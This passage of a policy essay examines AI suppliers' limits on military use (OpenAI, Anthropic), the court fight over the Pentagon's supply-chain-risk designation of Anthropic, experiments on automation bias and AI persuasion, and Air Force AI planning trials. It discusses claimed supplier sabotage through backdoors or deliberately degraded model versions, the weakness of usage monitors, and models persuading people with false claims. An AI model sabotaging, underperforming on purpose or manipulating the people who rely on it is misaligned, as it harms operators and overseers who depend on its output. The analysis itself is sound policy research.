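OpenAI describes its red line as no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause in its contract is narrower. The clause applies only where existing rules require human control, which they may rarely do. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a human in the loop, and it is debatable whether that amounts to requiring human control. If it does not, the clause adds little to the rules that already bind the Pentagon.

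OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this is probably wrong under long-standing American contract law. The published wording gives them some support, because it cites the 2023 directive by date only in a sentence about testing, while the clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date. This matters in practice because the Pentagon will soon update the directive, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

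OpenAI has other safeguards besides the clause. It runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and it will have engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. It argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require "edge deployment", meaning the model runs on the weapon itself. This is a good argument about a drone that must keep choosing targets after losing its radio link, but it doesn't work for the countdown in the warehouse example, where the model stays at headquarters and the drone only needs a point to fly to.

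### What the limits allowed

The table applies each side's wording to two versions of the warehouse strike: the single proposal, which an officer must approve, and the countdown, in which the strike goes ahead unless an officer objects. The answers are interpretations because none of the texts mentions these arrangements.

| Source of the wording | What it rules out | Single proposal | Countdown |
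| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's usage policy | "lethal autonomous warfare" | Allowed | Unclear from the phrase alone |
| Amodei's statement | Weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely" | Allowed | Arguably allowed, since an officer can object |
| Parnell, for the Pentagon | Weapons that work "without human involvement" | Allowed | Arguably allowed, for the same reason |
| OpenAI's contract | Independently directing autonomous weapons where a rule requires human control | Allowed | Barred only if such a rule exists |

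All four wordings allow a model to nominate the warehouse as a target, rank it above nine other sites and draft the legal note, as long as a person approves the strike. Amodei said the Pentagon already used Claude for operational planning and intelligence analysis, among other things, and he called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital. Anthropic's limit would apparently have permitted everything Claude reportedly did in the Iran war.

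It is less clear whether Amodei's definition covers a weapon that counts down and fires unless somebody objects. Directive 3000.09 would treat it as autonomous, though supervised by an operator. Read literally, Amodei's definition covers fewer weapons than the Pentagon's own policy. He may well have meant to include such a weapon, but the word "entirely" in his definition suggests otherwise.

Anthropic's reason for the limit also applies to some of what it allowed. If a model is too unreliable to choose a target alone, its advice is safe only when the person approving it can catch its mistakes. An officer who approves the page on the warehouse in 20 seconds will not find the lorry driver's note about the flour. Anthropic's limit depended on a human decision, but the published terms set no standard for how carefully the person had to decide. There was a good reason to leave that out, because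 a company that told officers how long to study each file would have come much closer to running military operations, which the Pentagon was already accusing Anthropic of trying to do.

### Could a supplier detect a breach?

If a headquarters had changed the single proposal into the countdown, Anthropic almost certainly could not have detected the change by monitoring its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The company cannot see what military users type. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block requests.

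OpenAI is better placed because it runs classifiers, programs that flag text that looks like a forbidden use, and it says its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But staff could send the same request in both versions of the strike, asking for the best way to hit the warehouse tonight. The versions differ in what another program does with the answer, and that program may run on a military network that OpenAI cannot see. Training the model to refuse has the same weakness, because the request does not show whether an officer will read the reply.

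Breaches are harder to detect when a general-purpose model does many kinds of work. Finding a purpose-built target recognizer on a drone that attacks on its own would be strong evidence of a breach, but finding a language model at a headquarters would not prove one, since the model may be translating letters. OpenAI's cleared engineers might find out how staff had connected the model to other software, but the company does not explain how much of that setup they can inspect.

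A supplier can also ask its customers how they use its model. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Michael nevertheless listed the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk, which may make other suppliers reluctant to ask.

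### The supplier's influence as a security risk

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from supplying the Pentagon's sensitive information systems. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and that the company's terms would give it "an operational veto". He later added that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

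The concern is most plausible for future versions of a model. A company that sells rifles cannot alter them after delivery, but an AI company trains every new version of its model, and the armed forces will want new versions because old ones soon fall behind. Nobody can reliably predict everything a model will do from its internal numbers, and testers cannot try every task officers might give it. If the company also objects to some lawful missions, it has an opportunity and a motive to make the next version worse at them. Judge Gregory Katsas raised part of this argument at the appeal hearing in May, when he said that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

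Judge Rita Lin rejected the government's case in California on 27 August. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about backdoors. The evidence showed that a delivered model does not change, that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism and that it violated the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", not open disagreement about a contract. Michael had emailed Amodei the morning after Hegseth signed the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close here".

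Hegseth had also relied on a second statute, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review his use of it. That court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, summarises the opinions in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk under this law without any bad motive, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

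On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

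The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any supplier that wants to enforce its limits. Anthropic's best evidence that it posed no threat was that it could neither detect nor stop a breach of its own terms. A supplier that could do both would fit the majority's description of a risk more closely. OpenAI appears to have more control over its model in use than Anthropic had, but the Pentagon signed a contract with it. The Pentagon could reply that a company that accepts all lawful purposes has less reason to interfere. That is fair, but it means the risk came mainly from Anthropic's disagreement, which is close to what Lin concluded.

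### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who permits the wrong uses of force, but not the managers of an AI company. If every supplier wrote its own limits, the missions open to a commander would depend partly on which model the headquarters had bought. Vague limits would add to the problem, because an officer with minutes to decide how to defend a base against drones should not have to work out whether a company's lawyers would call the defence "lethal autonomous warfare". Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces uncertain what they can rely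 on.

Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability. A model can be unfit for a lawful use, and the company that built it has special knowledge of how it fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. An engine maker that refuses to certify its engine for a certain aircraft is not making defence policy. The Pentagon can answer that it tests models itself and may reach a different conclusion about their reliability. Even so, a company doesn't have to sell a product for a purpose it believes will get people killed by mistake.

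The surveillance limit is harder to defend on grounds of reliability. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main argument was that the law has fallen behind the technology. Deciding when to change the law is normally a job for elected representatives. The company may still refuse to take part, as any business may refuse work it thinks is wrong.

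These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests, because both allow the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Lin wrote that it was free to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Much of the litigation arose because the government went further. Hegseth had also forbidden every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that this order had no statutory basis.

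Because the Pentagon can buy from other companies, a supplier's limit is also a weak substitute for a public rule. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of an autonomous weapon, if the Pentagon respected it, but it could not keep out another company's model. OpenAI's contract adds a barrier only where OpenAI's safeguards work or another rule already requires human control.

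## Experiments on people who receive machine advice about using force

Anthropic's limit on warfare, like the official definitions, relied on a person making the final decision. Psychologists have tested how people make such decisions after receiving a machine's advice. In an experiment, unlike in a war, researchers know which answers are right and can see what each person would have decided without the advice.

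### Random advice in a simulated drone task

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated a series of drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. They then received a robot's opinion, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile.

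The robot could not process images, so its opinion was worthless. It contradicted participants in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. Participants did not know this, although the robot's introduction warned them that it could make mistakes.

| | Students in a laboratory | American adults online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
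| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people were right less than half the time in the rounds where the robot contradicted them. Accuracy over the whole task fell less, from 65 percent to roughly 53 percent, because the robot agreed with them in the other half of the rounds. Participants changed their decisions to fire about as often as their identifications. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

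When the robot happened to agree with them, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer could make a similar mistake if a model supported a target file using the same reports as the analyst who wrote it.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed 65.1 percent of the answers that a plain machine contradicted in a text box, and 67.9 percent of those that an animated humanoid contradicted. The result may therefore apply to ordinary software on a screen.

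Carelessness doesn't fully explain why people changed their answers. Students who changed theirs had been 49 percent sure on average, compared with 66 percent for those who kept theirs. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is half sure should often defer to a more skilled partner, but these people were mistaken to believe the robot was skilled when they had no evidence of it.

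Participants also had no way to check, because the symbol had disappeared. An officer looking at the warehouse file, by contrast, can reopen the reports. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that researchers should repeat it with trained people. The task is most informative about decisions that nobody has the time or material to check, such as the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza.

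### Cadets and civilians

People can make three kinds of mistake with machine advice. They can accept advice that is wrong, which researchers call an error of commission. They can also fail to look for something the machine missed, which is an error of omission. An officer would make this error by trusting a summary that leaves out the lorry driver's note about the flour. Researchers count both errors as automation bias. The third mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is right, as an officer would by dismissing a model's correct warning about the flour. A remedy for one mistake can make another worse, since an officer who learns to distrust the machine may also ignore its good warnings.

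In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

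People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting the algorithm's advice, while those with a little experience tended to trust it too much. This tendency levelled off among the most experienced. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. However, the survey included few real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

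The survey dates from 2022, before ChatGPT. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also about 22 years old on average and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft.

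Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 percent). Both totals include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance during practice.

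The study cannot establish that military training explains the gap between cadets and civilians. The two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets chose to take part, for a small amount of course credit. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right against 52 percent for the civilians. The civilians were barely doing better than chance, so they had little reason to defend their answers. The gap remains after adjusting for this difference, but cadets differ from other students in many ways besides their training.

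Cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had supposedly been tested, changing 8.5 percent of their answers when the description mentioned extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it said the adviser was still undergoing tests. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. Relying on a testing label is sensible when it reflects reliability, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. The label could also mislead officers about a general-purpose model if engineers tested it on summaries and the staff then used it to rank targets.

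The figures for rejecting good advice are harder to interpret. Cadets were recorded as rejecting it in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice. But only half of the recommendations were right, so the cadets received about 258 good ones, and the reported 229 rejections would mean that they turned down almost nine in ten. The study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the total appears to include many cadets who started with the right answer and kept it when the algorithm agreed. The true rejection rate is probably much lower.

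People followed wrong advice far more often in the drone simulation than in the aircraft task. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the drone figure covers only rounds in which the robot contradicted the participant. Still, people in the easier aircraft rounds could look at the wing and the guide again, which is one likely reason for the difference.

People may be warier of machine advice on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared how participants responded to a robot adviser and a human one. Those with the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, but people may rely on a machine without noticing. A target recommendation also looks more like a statement of fact than a moral opinion, so an officer who would never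 ask a computer whether killing is justified might still accept its claim that a building contains shells.

### What the machine does not show

Errors of omission are the hardest of the three to study, because researchers have to measure what people did not do. The aircraft task could not detect them, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment from 2025, comes closer. Participants searched for undersea threats with and without software that marked possible targets. They relied on the marks reasonably, but when they were alert, the software did not help them detect or classify threats any better. With the marks, their detection did not get worse as they grew tired. However, fatigue made them more confident about false alarms, which is worrying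 for a headquarters that works through the night.

People may also keep making a machine's mistakes after they stop using it. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified images with help from a biased AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. After the researchers removed the AI, people who had used it kept making that mistake and extended it to ambiguous images. An army that wants an independent check on a ranking model might therefore need analysts who have not spent months working with the model.

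Omission is probably the most important language-model mistake to study, because people use summaries and rankings so that they can skip some of the material. A simple, direct test would be to put one decisive report in a folder of forty, give half of the analysts a summary that leaves it out, and count how many in each group find it. None of the experiments described here included such a test.

### The Patriot and Aegis systems

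Laboratory tasks last minutes, while armed forces shape people's habits over years. Two American air-defence systems, the Army's land-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis, give some idea of what difference this makes. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), both can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the Patriot's manufacturer, which describes it as an automated system with "man-in-the-loop (human) override".

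Patriot crews could override the system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but two of 11 launches brought down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American Navy jet, according to Breaking Defense. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew can intervene but lacks the skill to know when it should. Directive 3000.09 would nevertheless classify the weapon the same way whether its crew was poorly trained or expert.

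In the worst accident involving Aegis, the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. More trust in Aegis might have prevented the attack.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services use these systems. They find that organizations can use the same technology differently depending on their procedures, doctrine, training and certification, and that a choice in any of these areas can build in automation bias. They add that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but accidents remain possible.

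The comparison has no control group. Ships and land batteries defend different things, and a handful of accidents is too few to estimate a rate of over-reliance. Ding (2024) offers another explanation in *Machine Failing*, which studies both the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot accidents. Ding accepts that crew members made errors but argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software were central to the risk. The two accounts are compatible but lead to different remedies, since better training will not correct software that developers built without listening to its users.

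### Advice that comes with an argument

In these experiments and in air-defence systems, the machine mostly gives a short answer, such as "enemy" or "civilian". A language model can also give reasons and reply to objections, but researchers have measured the effect of this mainly in politics.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

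| Who did the persuading | Average shift in agreement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

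The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across people and models, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

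Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a similar result with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. People rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it, and trusted AI more afterwards.

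People may also put up less resistance to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone debated a matter of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince something whose position was fixed. For the same reason, a staff officer who would challenge a colleague's plan might not challenge a model's.

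### Why political persuasion may not carry over

Even in politics, persuasion in experiments may not lead to much influence outside them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

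The researchers point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument, so experiments that require participants to do so probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues more cautiously that turning persuasive ability into influence may be harder than it looks.

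This reason for doubt is much weaker in a headquarters, because an officer who must approve or reject a proposal cannot ignore it as a voter can ignore a leaflet. It also does not matter much that the effect fades, because a strike may follow the officer's decision within hours. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people still kept 1.9 points of an initial 12.9-point shift five to ten months after their conversations.

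Targeting differs from the experiments in other ways. An officer judging whether a warehouse contains shells is answering a question of fact, and may have photographs, colleagues and a lawyer to consult. Participants considered whether Britain should adopt a policy, which depends largely on values, and they had no duty to get the answer right. The experimental models were also instructed to persuade, whereas a headquarters model would normally be instructed to inform. That difference shrinks if someone asks the model to write the case for striking a target, because it will then collect arguments on one side.

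The form of the advice matters too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. The reported differences imply a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A one-page target proposal is more like the message. If the officer questions the model about the proposal, which otherwise looks like good practice, the exchange becomes more like the conversation, and the officer may end up more convinced without having checked anything outside the exchange.

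Changing people's opinions is also different from changing their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on both. Hackenburg and colleagues cite that research but note that the two effects can be unrelated, and that dense information, which works best on opinions, works less well on political action. Their own charity experiment supports a link between persuasion and action, though donating a few pence is very different from approving a strike. People who had talked with the AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group did, and people who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

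People cannot reliably notice false claims in a fluent stream of information. This finding is the most likely to carry over to a military headquarters because it does not depend on politics or on a wish to persuade. Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, but an officer with a minute to read a page of reasons can inspect very few of them. The experiments did not test serving officers or ask anyone to approve a target that a language model had recommended, so the size of the effect in a headquarters is unknown.

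### Remedies for over-reliance

A common proposal is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues did this, and people still abandoned most of the answers that the robot contradicted. No comparison group saw the advice first, so judging first may have helped somewhat, but it was not enough. Recording people's initial answers did make it possible to measure how often the advice changed their minds.

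A stronger version makes people think for a set period before they see the advice, or shows it only if they ask. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance among people planning healthy meals. They suggest trying the measures on decisions about force, but did not test this themselves. The measures also take time, so they suit a target list prepared weeks before a war better than an attack on a launcher that is about to move.

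Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review of the research, write that the most effective designs prompt people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A language model can attach a plausible explanation to any recommendation, so showing the officer the driver's original note would probably help more than showing the model's reasons for discounting it.

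Warnings have worked against political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some people to read a general warning before they talked with a model that was meant to change their views, and the warning gave them some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect. One group in that study also saw the chatbot's exact instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which simply labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Knowing a model's purpose apparently helps people more than knowing that they are dealing with a machine. For targeting, the equivalent might be to show the approving officer the request that produced a proposal, since a response to "make the case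 for striking this building" warrants more suspicion than a response to "assess this building". A warning about the model's purpose would give the officer little help in catching unintentional errors.

Changing the model may be easier than changing its users. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, an instruction to give only accurate information made the model much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Later corrections also reversed participants' false beliefs. Such an instruction can stop a model from deliberately inventing claims, but it cannot correct an outdated record, like the one for the school in Minab, which the model would still repeat.

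In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose one system is wrong about 10 targets in 100 and its wary users catch eight of the mistakes, while another is wrong about one in 100 and its trusting users catch none. Fewer mistakes still get through with the second system, one rather than two. But its users no longer catch any, and they will be unprepared if the system is used on an unfamiliar kind of building and starts to fail more often.

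Training and careful screen design also depend on the organization wanting its staff to check. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias, a fault in an individual's judgment, from standing instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The officers who described Lavender said the army had stopped requiring them to look at the underlying intelligence. A well-trained cadet in that position might notice more mistakes, but looking for them would mean doing more than the orders required.

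## Trials in which AI drafts the military plan

Planning comes before target selection, because analysts look for targets that fit the commander's guidance. They look for bridges, depots and lorries if the plan is to stop shells reaching the enemy's front line, and for radars if it is to blind the enemy's air defences. Definitions based on selecting and engaging targets do not mention planning. Armed forces are now testing software that drafts courses of action.

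### From orders to ranked options

A language model that drafts plans starts with much the same documents as a human staff. In DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, human planners and AI tools each received about 20 pages, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The documents included the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation should achieve, and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers with each one's chance of defeating a given target. A model is less likely to invent facts when it works from data that people have checked.

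The model also needs limits, such as the rules of engagement, the fuel available and a deadline. It then proposes combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes. Other programs can do the exact calculations, such as checking whether a bomber has enough fuel to return, and the model can revise or drop the plans that fail. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that uses a language model to generate courses of action.

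The Air Force split the planning among three tools in MASH, a May 2026 experiment that Henley (2026) describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The first tool recommended possible actions against a target. The second ranked the weapons or other capabilities suited to each action. The third built a full plan around each pairing of action and capability by adding the support it needed, which for a bomber might include a tanker, a jammer and an intelligence aircraft.

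The plans then need to be ranked. Suppose the software takes each plan's percentage chance of success and subtracts points for every civilian death it expects. One plan has a 90 percent chance of success and ten expected deaths, and another has an 80 percent chance and one expected death. With a deduction of half a point per death, the first plan ranks higher, 85 to 79.5, but with a deduction of two points, the second does, 78 to 70. Whoever sets the deduction therefore decides which plan ranks first. A language model can also rank plans without a formula, by writing that one fits the commander's intent better, and then nobody can look up how much civilian deaths counted.

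In DASH 2, held in July 2025, battle managers saw a ranked list of weapons for each task, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's on-site report, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Wood and colleagues warn that how such a list presents each option can also sway people.

### The DASH experiments

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. At each event in Las Vegas, programmers have about two weeks to build a tool for one part of planning. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try the tool in a simulated conflict. The Air Force wants AI to draft plans as a staff officer does, not to order the use of lethal force as a commander does, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

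Four companies and a team of military programmers worked with American and Canadian battle managers in DASH 1. Six companies and a military team built the tools for each of the next two events, and British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH 3. The main figures come from official accounts. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers DASH 1, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) covers DASH 2, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) covers DASH 3.

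| Experiment | Task for the software | Speed | Options | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Find possible actions against a target or other object | Average decision time cut seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to identified targets | Under ten seconds | 30 times as many as human-only teams | Accuracy on par with humans |
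| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | More than humans produced | Best tool 97% viable, humans 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | No count released | No viability rate released |

The official accounts don't identify which tools used language models. Some probably did, since the organisers of DASH 3 watched for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, and mentioned language models as a particular risk.

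In DASH 1, the battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Officials gave conflicting figures for DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures a 400-fold difference in plans per second. But Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Ten plans is also only about three times as many as three, not 30 times. The officials may have been describing different tools or measures, so none of these ratios is safe to quote as the general result.

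General Claude also said some of the machine plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An officer could easily miss this mistake because the weapon suits the target on a clear day. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule and said people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

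Two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to look through 6,000. Battle managers can consider only those near the top, so the ranking eliminates most solutions before a person reviews them. One company's recommendations were about 70 percent valid. If that company also generated 6,000 solutions, about 1,800 would not have worked. The Department of War says a single change to the algorithm would have raised the rate above 90 percent, but that is a projection rather than a test result.

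### What counted as a viable plan

Henley reports the 97 percent from DASH 3 as the share of plans that were "viable and tactically valid", but does not give the criteria or say who applied them. A plan might pass because the aircraft had enough fuel and the weapon suited the target. It is unclear whether a plan could fail because its target was poorly chosen or unlawful.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against human performance in general. Using the average of all the tools would be fairer. One lieutenant who took part described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point but not perfect.

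Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several more reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The team behind the best tool had cleaned the data and reworked the spreadsheets so its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The 48 percent figure therefore reflects how people performed on a hard, unfamiliar task, and is weak evidence of how a staff would perform when planning the kind of operation it has practised for years.

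DASH 3 also did not test whether the software had overcome the cloud problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced events such as airfield closures. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, but a plan with the wrong sensor for the weather leaves out a fact without inventing one.

Linking the tools, as in MASH, adds another risk. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. The battle managers evaluated the software's logic for faults, and Henley writes that the plans improved during the second week. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that early trends showed a similar gain in speed but analysis was continuing.

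In a later DASH, a Space Force member led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or viability figures for this DASH. Ohlund said the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real planning, but they will make viability harder to score.

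AI output is easier to check when the task is narrow. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's battle management programmes, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like when the software's job is limited. Someone who matches weapons to targets every day may spot a bad match. Few people can judge a whole plan covering aircraft, ships, satellites and cyber attacks as easily, yet the software could help most with plans of that kind.

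### Thunderforge

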